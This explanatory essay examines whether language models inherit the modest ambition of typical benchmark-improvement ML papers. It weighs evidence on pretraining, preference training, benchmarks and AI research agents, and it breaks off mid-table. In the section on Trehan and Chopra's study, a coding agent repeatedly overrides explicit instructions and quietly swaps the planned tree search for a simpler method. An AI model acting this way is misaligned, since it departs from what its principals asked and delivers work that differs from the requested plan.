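# Do language models learn unambitious research choices from the typical machine learning paper?

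## How language models learn from papers, and what a typical machine learning paper is

Language models learn about research partly from published papers. Many machine learning papers report a modest gain on a standard benchmark, which is a fixed dataset or task with a score that researchers use to compare methods. The question is whether models therefore propose similarly modest work when asked for research ideas.

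### From training text to a research idea

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Developers build these models in two broad stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model goes through an enormous collection of documents and predicts each token from the text before it. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This objective is the same whether a paper is weak or great research.

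Many developers do not disclose their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI released everything used to build its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that web pages supplied 76.1% of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the pretraining mix. Academic PDFs supplied 13.6% and a separate set of preprints 0.86%, so academic documents made up about one token in seven. These documents cover many subjects, so the share from machine learning papers is smaller still. The mix also departs from the natural proportions of the internet. The team gave extra weight to science and software pages. It also used a classifier to rate web text, then repeated the highest-rated text up to seven times and discarded the lowest-rated.

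After pretraining, a model can continue documents but is not especially good at answering questions, according to Anthropic's *Glossary* for developers. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained first to imitate example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and a program rewards results that pass a check. Other developers have people rank answers and train the model towards the higher-ranked ones. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues spent on their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, but the time a stage takes is a poor measure of how much it influences the model. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.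 Rankings and rewards can also favour answers that are rare in the pretraining text, so papers alone may not determine how ambitious a model is.

Suppose someone asks a language model to propose a project on how computers read charts. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats several hundred times to produce a proposal. Sending the same request again will usually produce a different proposal, because training gives the model a probability distribution over possible proposals rather than one stored idea, and each answer is a sample from that distribution. The distribution also depends on the request, so adding five recent papers or an instruction to be ambitious changes which proposals are probable.

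Sampling temperature controls how often the software picks the most probable tokens, by rescaling the probabilities before each draw. Suppose that after "We propose a new" the model gives "method" a probability of 60%, "dataset" 30% and "theory" 10%. At the standard setting, "theory" appears one time in ten. At a very low temperature "method" appears almost every time, and at a high one the three words become closer to equally likely. The University of New Mexico's guide to language models warns against treating temperature as a control for creativity, because a high temperature makes text more varied and more likely to be incoherent, without reliably making it more creative. Some current models don't let users change the temperature. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any value other than the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software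 to language models.

### The anatomy of a benchmark-improvement paper

Machine learning conference papers often report beating the state of the art (SOTA), the best score reported so far on a benchmark. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) described this habit and how it encourages readers to infer that the paper's innovation caused the difference in scores. A benchmark-improvement paper is one whose main claim is that a new or changed method scores higher on existing benchmarks.

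Here is an invented one. The known task is answering questions about charts, and the benchmark holds 10,000 questions with fixed answers. A team takes the best published system and alters it in three ways. The new system crops each chart to the relevant region before answering, its training objective has an extra term, and its training data include copies of charts in different colours. The team names the paper after the cropping step. Its central table looks like this:

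| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best published system | 71.4% |
| New system | 73.0% |
| New system without cropping | 72.7% |
| New system without the extra training term | 72.9% |
| New system without recoloured charts | 71.9% |

The top two rows show the main result, a gain of 1.6 points. The other three form an ablation study, in which researchers remove one part of a method at a time and measure how the score changes. Researchers do this because a new method usually combines several parts, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains, and the main result compares only the full combination with a baseline. In the invented table, the recoloured charts account for 1.1 points and the cropping for 0.3, so the idea in the title contributes little of the gain. (The separate losses add up to 1.5 points rather than 1.6 because the parts of a system can interact.)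 The ablation would not show whether recoloured charts help on any other benchmark.

Many papers give the reader less than this. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that authors too often propose many tweaks without a proper ablation, which hides the source of the gain. The top two rows also deserve suspicion, because most comparisons between methods appear in papers that introduce one of the methods. According to *Position* (2024), these comparisons usually favour the new method, partly because its inventors know it far better than they know its competitors. In a well-known check, Melis and colleagues (2018) found that older language models beat newer ones once their settings were tuned carefully enough, contrary to published results.

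A typical machine learning paper applies an altered method to a known task, then reports a table of scores and an ablation. Language models are trained to predict text, so they could learn to continue this regular pattern. The argument that models learn to be only as ambitious as these papers starts from that pattern.

### What "the typical paper" can mean

The modal paper is the most common kind of paper in a literature, and which kind that is depends on how finely one sorts the papers. *LINEAGE* (2026), a benchmark built from AI papers, uses four classes: methodology, benchmark, survey and others. Any paper that proposes a new model, algorithm or framework counts as methodology, even if it also introduces a dataset. A paper with a wholly new kind of neural network would therefore be in the same class as the chart paper. Showing that benchmark-improvement papers are the most common kind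 would require counting them separately from other methodology papers.

The modal paper is the most common kind of paper. It is easy to confuse with the paper of average quality, the full spread of papers, or the rare best ones. In a hypothetical literature of 100 papers, 50 improve on benchmarks, 15 introduce datasets, 15 analyse why existing methods work or fail, 10 are theory, 8 are surveys, and 2 start a line of work that hundreds of later papers follow. The modal paper in this literature is a benchmark-improvement paper.

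A system that imitated the most common type of paper would always propose a benchmark improvement, and its proposals would never resemble the other half of the literature.

Imitating average quality is different, because it determines how good a proposal is but not what kind it is. A middling theory paper and a middling dataset would both qualify. The average can also be misleading, because if quality means influence on later work, the two papers that open new lines of research raise the mean above most of the 100.

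A system that imitated the full spread would reproduce the proportions. Someone who asked it for one idea would get a benchmark improvement half the time. Someone who asked for 500 would get about ten that resemble the two exceptional papers, and would then face the job of telling them apart from the other 490. (Resembling an exceptional paper is of course easier than being one.)

A system that imitated only the best papers would try to start new lines of work whenever anyone asked. It would have only two examples to learn from, and it would often fail, because most such attempts do.

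Pretraining pushes a model to match the real frequencies in its data, including those of rare kinds of paper. Sampling at a low temperature shifts its output towards the most likely choices. Post-training or a well-chosen request could shift the output towards the best papers, or narrow it further. So even if half of all machine learning papers are benchmark improvements, a model won't necessarily propose only those.

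Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, sorted the ideas behind 11,683 published papers from three machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. A language model gave each idea one of seven labels for the gap that motivates it, such as a contradiction or a missing explanation, and one of seven for the way it makes its contribution. They summarised the spread as normalised entropy, which is 0 when every paper has the same label and 1 when all seven labels are equally common. Human papers scored 0.926 for the gap and 0.920 for the contribution. By this sorting the literature is broad, though the sample includes natural science and the labels don't measure the size of the advance, so the chart paper and a landmark paper could share both labels.

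### Research taste, and the difference between a problem and an approach

Research taste is judgement about which problems to pursue and which approaches to try, before the results are known. Writers differ on how much the term covers. *Research Taste Exercises* (Chris Olah, 2021) limits it roughly to the ability to choose good problems. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes choosing what to read and which methods to try, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) adds designing experiments and interpreting their results. Chen and colleagues use the term differently, to mean the mix of problems and contributions that a source tends to produce, which is closer to what the last few paragraphs called the spread.

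Choosing a problem and choosing an approach to it can be separate decisions. The invented team's problem was how to raise the score on a chart benchmark, and its approach was cropping and the rest. It could have asked why systems misread charts, or whether the benchmark's questions require reading the chart at all. Even a clever cropping method would leave both questions unanswered.

TasteVal tests only the choice of approach. Each of its eight tasks gives a model a fixed research problem. The model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, while the same separate coding agent does the programming in every run. Human experts attempted the same tasks under the same conditions. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The tasks give quick feedback by design, and Jaffe and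 Sherburn set the problems, so the result does not show which problems Opus 5.5 would have picked.

Zhong and colleagues let models choose the research problem. They gave the models the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared the resulting proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches. This apparent reversal of the TasteVal result, with approaches as the weak point, may reflect differences between the studies. The models in TasteVal saw the outcome of each experiment before designing the next, whereas those in IdeaTaste wrote their proposals without running anything. IdeaTaste's main score also measured agreement with human researchers rather than success.

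People still seem to choose the research problems in working laboratories. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites an assessment in which the evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on AI agents to set research agendas.

Taste is also hard to grade. According to Olah, a real test of an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback only a few times a year. Asking experts is quicker, but they disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare pairs of AI safety research proposals, and estimated that they agree on 77% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement would presumably be lower if the estimate had not been restricted to judgements held with strong confidence and made after discussion of disagreements.

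### What "incremental" describes

A paper is incremental if it takes a small step beyond earlier work, whether or not the paper itself is correct. Reviewers at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, give each submission a separate score for soundness, and *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used those scores to label 1,099 research proposals.

If the team had tuned the old system as carefully as its own, the chart paper would be correct if the gain survived and wrong if it vanished, but incremental either way. An ambitious paper can also be wrong because of unfair tuning, with more at stake. Small steps can still be valuable. Lipton and Steinhardt count data preparation and the careful tuning of settings among the common sources of real empirical progress.

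In Kanke's experiment, six models proposed 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers on language processing, and a separate AI agent then tried to carry out every one. Panels of language models judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper with an idea that was not obvious. The other 121 were either obvious or confined to checking, repeating or explaining what the paper had already done. Different judges would give different counts, since how obvious an idea looks is a matter of taste.

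## The case that models inherit the ambition of the typical paper

Several researchers argue that a language model's research ideas will be about as ambitious as the papers in its training data. For machine learning, the argument has four steps:

1. Small, safe gains dominate the published literature.
2. Training a model to predict text teaches it to reproduce whatever is common in that text.
3. When someone asks the model for research ideas, it will therefore mostly propose small, safe gains.
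4. More text of the same kind cannot cure this, because it contains the same mix of papers.

The argument can hold even if a model occasionally proposes something bold, as long as its usual proposal is modest. The people quoted below mostly defend one or two of its steps, and several are writing about science in general.

### What a typical paper is for

The machine learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) wrote in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* that researchers had mainly used their skills to produce mediocre "messy middle" papers that had a decent chance of acceptance. Most projects end with promising but not groundbreaking results, and someone who has spent a year on one will understandably want to publish it.

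This is an insider's impression of how good papers are. It is not based on a count, and it does not cover what kind of research the papers do. Raffel also does not draw the gloomier conclusions. He had heard that language models were worse at coming up with ideas than at the rest of research, but he suspected this might soon change.

### Why a text predictor might favour the safe idea

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued partly from experience in *The Einstein AI model* (2025). He had been a straight-A student who could predict the exam questions, but he became a mediocre PhD researcher who could invent little beyond useless variations on known theories. He thought this was because breakthroughs require people to question what they have learned. Copernicus, for example, contradicted all the knowledge of his time, which Wolf likened to a training dataset, when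 he proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun. Wolf argued that language models mostly fill the gaps between things people already know, which he called "manifold filling". He concluded that AI developers were building "very obedient students, not revolutionaries".

Wolf described the mechanism in an interview for Nolan's (2025) *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*: "Models are just trying to predict the most likely thing." He added that in almost every big discovery, the most likely thing is not the one people want. He also thought that asking the question was the hard part of science, and that models were very bad at it.

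Wolf anticipated the objection that AI systems had already surprised experts, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did with a famous move in the board game Go. He considered the move an excellent answer to a question set by the rules, and thought the equivalent of a scientific revolution would be inventing Go. He expected models to find a more elegant proof than the best mathematicians could, but said this would not count either. He proposed testing a model that has no knowledge of a recent discovery to see whether it begins to ask the right questions.

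Wolf estimated that science has only one or two such breakthroughs a year. A model could fall far short of them and still propose something better than another 1.6-point gain on a chart benchmark. His essay therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the four steps do.

The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) argues that predicting the next token "inherently biases models toward local coherence and incremental extrapolation", and suggests other training objectives, such as predicting several tokens at once. If that were right, even a model trained only on landmark papers would propose small steps. But the objective is the same for ambitious and unambitious papers, so the mix of papers seems a more likely cause.

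### Consensus as the starting point

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, put much of the blame on that mix. They describe scientific publishing as a filter, with peer review favouring conclusions over the process that led to them, positive results over negative ones, and ideas that fit the prevailing theory over ideas that challenge it. A model trained on the published papers learns the field's consensus as its prior, or starting estimate of what is plausible. It can generalise to new cases that resemble its training data, but the most important discoveries often don't resemble that data.

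Bisht and colleagues use the quasicrystal as an example. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, meaning it looked the same after a fifth of a turn. According to an established theorem, no periodic crystal, one whose atoms repeat at regular intervals, could produce such a pattern. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years. The pattern came from a solid whose atoms are ordered but never repeat exactly, and Shechtman won a Nobel Prize in 2011. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern because it contradicted the training text.

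Bisht and colleagues did not test a model on this case, and the story partly weakens their argument, because human scientists who had learned the same theorem also rejected the finding. Shechtman had a measurement, which he could not have got from reading. In response to the general point that humans are biased too, Bisht and colleagues compare AI with science as a whole, where replication and criticism eventually correct individual mistakes. They doubt that asking several models would provide the same correction, because 12 models they tested gave similar hypotheses.

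Their argument covers natural science but not mathematics. A proof checker accepts a proof or reports the error within seconds, whereas making a candidate battery material can take months, and the result still needs interpretation. Their argument applies more strongly when it is harder for a system to detect its mistakes. Machine learning seems to fall in between, because small experiments give quick scores but feedback on whole research directions is slow.

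Bisht and colleagues also concede that models can connect ideas from separate fields, as Claude Shannon did when he combined probability theory and electrical engineering to found information theory. This is a large concession, since a bold machine learning proposal could consist of such a connection. But they think models are unlikely to come up with an idea that directly contradicts the literature.

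### A measured case of rare ideas becoming rarer

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, tested something close to the claim that training reproduces what is common. They took recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the puzzle each one addressed, and had 26 models propose hypotheses. They looked for null hypotheses, which predict no effect, no relationship or no difference. Human authors proposed these infrequently, and every model proposed them even less often. Even systems that could search the web rarely proposed them.

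The researchers' explanation is that scientists seldom publish null results, so models see few of them. Elsewhere they describe AI as "optimized to reproduce the modal pattern of its training data", which is close to the view that models learn unambitious research choices from the typical paper.

A perfect imitator would have proposed null hypotheses as often as the human authors did. The models proposed them less often, so something made a rare kind of idea rarer. The cause may not have been pretraining, because the models had also gone through post-training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced a wider range of hypotheses than the others, which is evidence against the idea that the training text fixes the range. Null hypotheses are also not necessarily ambitious, even though they are uncommon.

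### Four attempts at an autonomous machine learning paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) provides evidence from machine learning itself. Trehan and Chopra built a chain of AI agents to take a project from idea to finished paper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro combined pairs of existing papers into ideas and planned the experiments, and Anthropic's Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. Trehan and Chopra picked four ideas with help from AI reviewers and from researchers who wrote the source papers. Three failed during coding or evaluation. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

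Among six recurring failures they list "bias toward training data defaults". The instances are quite mundane:

- For a project on the card game Hanabi, the coding agent kept installing an old DeepMind package that nobody maintains any more. Even after it had the correct replacement, it would misread an unrelated error as a problem with the replacement and switch back.
- On Modal, a cloud computing service, it used an outdated command for making local files available, despite instructions and current documentation.
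- With HarmBench, a dataset for testing AI safety, it looked for standard columns named "Prompt" and "Response" and ignored the dataset's own structure.

In each case a frequent pattern overrode an explicit instruction. If the same happened with research ideas, telling a model to be ambitious might not be enough. But these are coding habits, and preferring a familiar software package is quite different from preferring a familiar research question.

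Another failed project bears more directly on ambition. The fairly ambitious plan was to train a model of an unpredictable environment together with a planner that searches through possible futures. A researcher who had worked on one of the source papers saw a real gap in the research but warned that the difficulty was probably why nobody had filled it. When training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, the coding agent abandoned the tree search for a less ambitious actor-critic method, a standard design in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift.

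The one successful paper doesn't fit the argument either, because its main contribution was to explain why a method for detecting jailbreaks fails, not to improve a benchmark result. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around safety training, and the paper tested whether inconsistency among a model's answers could reveal them. Reviewers valued it as a careful negative result.

Four projects can't show how common any of these failures are, as Trehan and Chopra acknowledge, and the models date from 2025. People also chose the three research areas, and the instruction to combine two papers limited what the agents could propose.

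*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar loss of ambition. Its team gave frontier agents research questions, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing and model use. Expert reviewers found some of the proposed directions impressive, but the agents quickly dropped them on the basis of low-quality or synthetic data. The reviewers rejected both finished papers. Cases like these suggest that a model's ideas can be bolder than its completed research, so judging its ambition from finished papers alone could be misleading.

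### What Andrej Karpathy saw in code and experiments

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, described a related problem with coding models to Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). He was writing software to train a small chatbot on eight processors, and the models kept trying to replace his own routine for synchronising them with the standard component. He thought the models had too much memory of typical ways of doing things and were "not very good at code that has never been written before".

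In March 2026 Karpathy described a closer parallel to the unambitious research proposal. He had built a system in which an AI agent does research by changing the design and training process of a small language model. In a Hacker News discussion with the user kraddypatties, he wrote that the agent seemed to default to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning" when it lacked more specific instructions. Hyperparameters are settings such as the size of each training step, and adjusting them is among the most incremental kinds of machine learning research.

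According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy predicted that every leading AI laboratory would automate research this way, with swarms of agents tuning small models and passing the best ideas on to larger ones. The Decoder reported that he expects less improvement in work that is hard to measure. On this view, a model with modest ideas could still make a lot of progress, as long as a score shows which ideas work.

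### Why more papers would not help

Bisht and colleagues argue that bigger models with better tools will not solve the problem, because a model cannot learn from more successful results what it would have learned from the missing failures. A search tool gives a model access to more papers, but not to anything the papers leave out. The group also thinks that adding AI critics doesn't help much, because critics only rank ideas that the underlying model has already produced. It cites an evaluation by Ríos-García and colleagues in which the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success at scientific tasks, and the software around it for 1.5%.

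The point about critics seems too strong. A critic that could pick out a few excellent proposals from hundreds would be very useful. The objection holds only if the model almost never produces excellent proposals, or if the critic shares the model's preference for familiar ones.

Karpathy told Patel that agents are poor at going beyond what exists on the internet, and might do better if they had memorized less. He would like researchers to remove some of a model's knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", its general ability to solve problems.

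The mix of papers that models learn from could also get worse. Raffel expects AI to cause a dramatic jump in mediocre conference submissions, and some of those will presumably end up in later training data.

Different training data might still fix the problem. Bisht and colleagues recommend training on public peer reviews, records of failed experiments and scientific simulators. They also want post-training that preserves a variety of ideas.

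### Evidence that could overturn each step

Counting papers by type could disprove the claim that most papers report small gains. Citation measures of disruption are less direct evidence, because they can show whether science is becoming more or less adventurous without showing what the typical paper is like.

If models trained only by imitation regularly outperformed all their sources, that would count against the claim that prediction reproduces what is common. Comparisons between AI proposals and published papers test the third step, that models propose small, safe gains. If the proposals were bolder than the papers, this step would fail even if the first two were true, perhaps because post-training or the wording of the request had changed what the models produce.

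To refute the claim that more text of the same kind cannot help, someone would need to show that models become more ambitious as they train on more of the same mix. Making models more ambitious by training them with rewards or on records of failed experiments would not refute the claim, but it would make the claim matter much less, because developers would have another way to fix the problem.

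## The case that the typical paper sets no limit

There are three quite different replies to this argument. Some researchers think papers are only where a model's training starts. Others think benchmark papers are a good thing to imitate. Others accept that models have narrow ideas but blame later training or the wording of the request. Most of them were not writing about AI research proposals, but their arguments bear on different steps:

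| Reply | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Papers are only a starting point | Step 3, that a model will mostly propose small, safe gains, and the reason for step 4, that more papers just contain more of the same mix |
| Benchmark papers are worth imitating | None of the steps as predictions. It denies that the outcome would be bad, because small gains add up to fast progress |
| Papers are not what makes the ideas narrow | The "therefore" in step 3. Models may well propose small, safe gains, but not because papers do |

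### Papers as a starting point

A collection of papers also records which work people later valued, because other papers cite and build on it. Developers can use that record. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) proposes using signals such as citations to train one model to judge which of two papers had more impact, and training another to suggest ideas, guided by the first model's judgements.

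Selection alone could make a large difference. If 500 proposals had the same proportions as the hypothetical literature, about 10 would be exceptional. Suppose a judge approves 90% of those and wrongly approves 10% of the rest. That leaves 9 exceptional proposals and 49 others, which raises the exceptional share from 2% to about 16%. Applying a second judge that is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes would raise it to about 62%. Further training could then make the model more likely to produce the kinds of proposal that were approved.

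The argument's weak point is its assumption that the judges make unrelated mistakes. Two judges that learned from the same citations would probably overrate the same fashionable ideas. Bisht and colleagues had a similar worry about AI critics.

Training can reward a model for results that have been checked, and these rewards do not depend on papers. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without copying human games. In machine learning research, a model could propose a change, a program could run the experiment, and training could favour proposals that worked. The literature would then matter mainly as the source of the model's first attempts. It would still matter a lot if the model almost never attempted anything bold, since training can only reward what the model tries. This reply does not rely on the theorems about when pure imitation can outperform its sources,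 because the model is no longer only imitating.

Both signals are incomplete. An experiment can show that an approach worked on a problem, but not that the problem was worth working on. Citations do reflect the choice of problem, but they can take years to accumulate. The 1997 paper on LSTM, a neural network design later used in voice assistants, gathered citations slowly for about a decade, according to *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026). A model that learned from citations in 2003 might have rated the paper poorly.

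### Why benchmark work may be worth imitating

The statistician David Donoho gives the fullest defence of benchmark research. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, credits recent progress in AI to three practices that came together over about a decade:

- Researchers share their data.
- They share code that anyone can run again.
- They compete on challenge problems, each with a public dataset, a fixed measure of performance and a public leaderboard.

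When all three are nearly effortless, Donoho calls the result frictionless reproducibility. A researcher who hears about a new result can rerun it within minutes, change something, and post a better score. Others then copy and alter that version. Without shared code, as in the Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings, competitors see who won but can't build on the winning method. Researchers who have data and code but no challenge lack an agreed task, so they can't tell which of two contributions did better.

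On this view, the typical paper is one step in a large collective search and should be judged as part of that search. Donoho describes papers in the field as "highly stereotyped press releases" for shared data and code, though he doesn't mean this as a criticism. Each paper makes a narrow claim that readers can check. He also thinks that if deep learning had not taken off in 2012, the same system of competition could have produced many of the same improvements with another technique.

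His best example of patience leading to success is CASP, a recurring contest in predicting protein shapes that has run since 1994. Entrants improved gradually for decades before DeepMind's AlphaFold won. In *Benchmarking Culture*, the machine learning researcher Benjamin Recht (2026) also points to AlphaFold, and concludes that "competitive testing on benchmarks can produce Nobel Prizes". Recht credits the ImageNet image-recognition contest with leading the field to adopt neural networks.

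If Donoho and Recht are right, a language model that proposes many variations on the chart paper could be useful, provided someone runs the experiments and shares the results. But it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from open competition, because computing power also grew over the same period, perhaps 10,000-fold since smartphones arrived by Donoho's estimate. Donoho also concedes that random tweaks can win a close contest by luck, and he relies on other researchers to notice.

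### Why rankings carry over when scores do not

Benchmark research is only worth imitating if a method that wins on one dataset tends to win on others. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and argues that they worked because the ranking of methods often carries over to new data, even though the scores do not. There were good reasons to doubt that benchmarks would work. In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Hardt and Recht explain that reusing test data invalidates the usual statistical guarantees, and that popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations.

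Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested this by building a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could while keeping its size. It has 1,000 different categories with 1,000 images each. The images come from a web crawl, and a program chose them by their captions, without people checking the labels. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known image-recognition designs on it from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each. The approximate results for the weakest and strongest were:

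| | ImageNet | ImageNot |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 57% | 40% |
| EfficientNet V2 | 85% | 60% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Scores fell sharply, but all nine designs finished in the same order. Their improvements over AlexNet also matched closely between the datasets, with a correlation of 0.99. This is plausibly because wrong labels and confusing images lower every method's score, which affects comparisons between methods much less than it affects any single score.

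This is strong evidence about landmark designs but weaker evidence about typical papers. Salaudeen and Hardt chose the nine designs for their influence, and some of the gaps between them were large. On a smaller dataset, the error bars of most of the best designs overlapped. The chart team's gain of 1.6 points could easily vanish or reverse on a different set of charts.

Rankings also depend on which tasks researchers choose. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) warns that this choice can favour some types of model and hold back others. The problem is worse with language models, because they have been trained on different amounts of material resembling the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, but much more consistently after each model had been trained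 on the task. Hardt adds that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, including a few weak models can change the order at the top.

### What a fixed score cannot choose

Even a perfectly reliable ranking would only compare answers to a question someone had already chosen. Recht himself made this point in a 2024 commentary on Donoho's paper. Lotfi and colleagues quote him as writing that machine learning "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible and ignores those where it isn't". Hill climbing means repeatedly making small changes and keeping those that raise the score.

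Lotfi and colleagues use this to make the most serious objection to Donoho's case. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became important for another. Engineers built graphics processors to draw images quickly, for example, and the same chips later made it practical to train large neural networks. A benchmark can't reward a use that nobody has thought of yet. A new approach also has to compete with methods that have had years of tuning, so researchers may abandon it before anyone discovers what it is good for.

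They accept that benchmarks helped produce modern AI, but say that the competition depended on earlier exploration. Neural networks could win in 2012 because some researchers had kept working on them while they were unfashionable. They also expect benchmarks to work less well for goals such as making AI safe or aligned with human values. People can agree whether a photograph contains a bird, but they disagree about what alignment means, so a benchmark may push the field towards whichever definition somebody happened to measure first.

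Nobody can count the discoveries that benchmark competition prevented, as the group concedes, but the objection still limits what follows from Donoho's argument. Small gains may add up to rapid progress as long as people keep choosing worthwhile problems and building new benchmarks for them. If language models took over those tasks too, and had learned only to raise scores on existing benchmarks, competing on benchmarks would not correct this.

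### When later training or the request narrows the ideas

Several researchers who study repetitive AI text put much of the blame on preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the problem to typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer familiar text to novel text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) credits Zhang and colleagues (2025) with finding that raters favour answers that were already more probable under the pretrained model, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

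A modest preference of this kind could have a large effect. Suppose a model at first proposes projects in the same proportions as the hypothetical literature, and training on people's choices then squares each probability and rescales them to add up to 100%. With no change in the papers the model learned from, benchmark improvements would rise from 50% of its proposals to about 80%, and exceptional proposals would fall from 2% to about 0.13%, or one in 780.

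*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) identifies another cause. Preference training usually penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier version, and the form of this penalty makes the model favour majority tastes too strongly. Suppose two answers start out equally probable and 60% of raters prefer the first. Under the standard formula, with the penalty at a commonly used weight of 0.1, the trained model gives the first answer about 98% of the time.

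Post-training data can also be narrow. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a cliché of AI stories, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. It also cites research that attributes differences in originality more to prompts than to models.

If the request is part of the problem, changing it should help. In a technique called verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, then draws one from the list. A researcher could ask for five project ideas this way instead of asking for one idea five times. If rarer kinds of ideas came back, the model must have learned them already, so its training papers could not have kept them out. But more varied ideas are not necessarily more ambitious, since all five could be small changes to different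 benchmarks.

Even if this reply is right, typical papers could still be partly responsible. In the example with squared probabilities, benchmark improvements gained most because they were already the most common kind of proposal. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) similarly describes output becoming less varied as it concentrates around whatever dominates the training data. So papers might determine which ideas a model proposes most often, while later training determines how heavily its proposals concentrate on them. Later training also does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on example answers could leave output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

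### Accepting one reply without the others

Someone can accept any one of these replies and reject the other two. Donoho credits progress to competition on benchmarks, not to the ambition of each entrant, so his case would hold even if papers alone made models unambitious and no later training could fix it. Lotfi and colleagues reject much of that case, but they could still accept that a model might learn better judgement from the record of which work mattered. Someone who blames preference training for narrow ideas can doubt both that citations teach taste and that leaderboards deserve so much attention.

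Later training could narrow a model's ideas or improve them, depending on what it rewards. Rewarding answers that people find agreeable could make ideas more conventional, while rewarding experiments that succeed could make them better.

One of these replies could fail without the others failing. If a model's ideas were just as narrow before preference training as after it, preference training could not have caused the narrowness, but rewards for checked results might still broaden the ideas. If those rewards didn't broaden them either, a model that proposed only small benchmark gains could still contribute to the kind of competition Donoho describes.

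## Why machine learning publishing rewards benchmark gains

The argument's first step is that small, safe gains dominate the published literature. In machine learning, this would mean that the most common kind of paper reports an improvement on a benchmark. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have published a sound count that separates such papers from other papers on new methods. Researchers have instead counted the merits that authors claim for their work, the words in their abstracts, and the datasets they use.

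### The merits that authors advertise

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, took the 100 most cited papers from four years (2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019) of two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, and labelled every sentence that presented some property of the research as desirable. These were the most common merits:

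| Merit | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation to other data or tasks | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

The 96% includes any paper with even one sentence about performance, so a theory paper with a short experiment at the end could qualify. At least 73 of the 100 papers must have advertised both performance and novelty, but so would the invented chart paper and many landmark papers.

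Birhane and colleagues also chose highly cited papers to study the ones that shape the field's values, not to describe the typical paper. Their results are better evidence of what authors think reviewers want. Most authors in the sample emphasised a new method or theoretical result. Very few emphasised using an existing method in a new area, and authors rarely criticised other people's datasets or goals.

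### How often abstracts mention the state of the art

A much larger count exists, but it is cruder. For *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), YongKyung Oh searched the abstracts of accepted papers at six conferences for "state-of-the-art" and its variants:

| Conference | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
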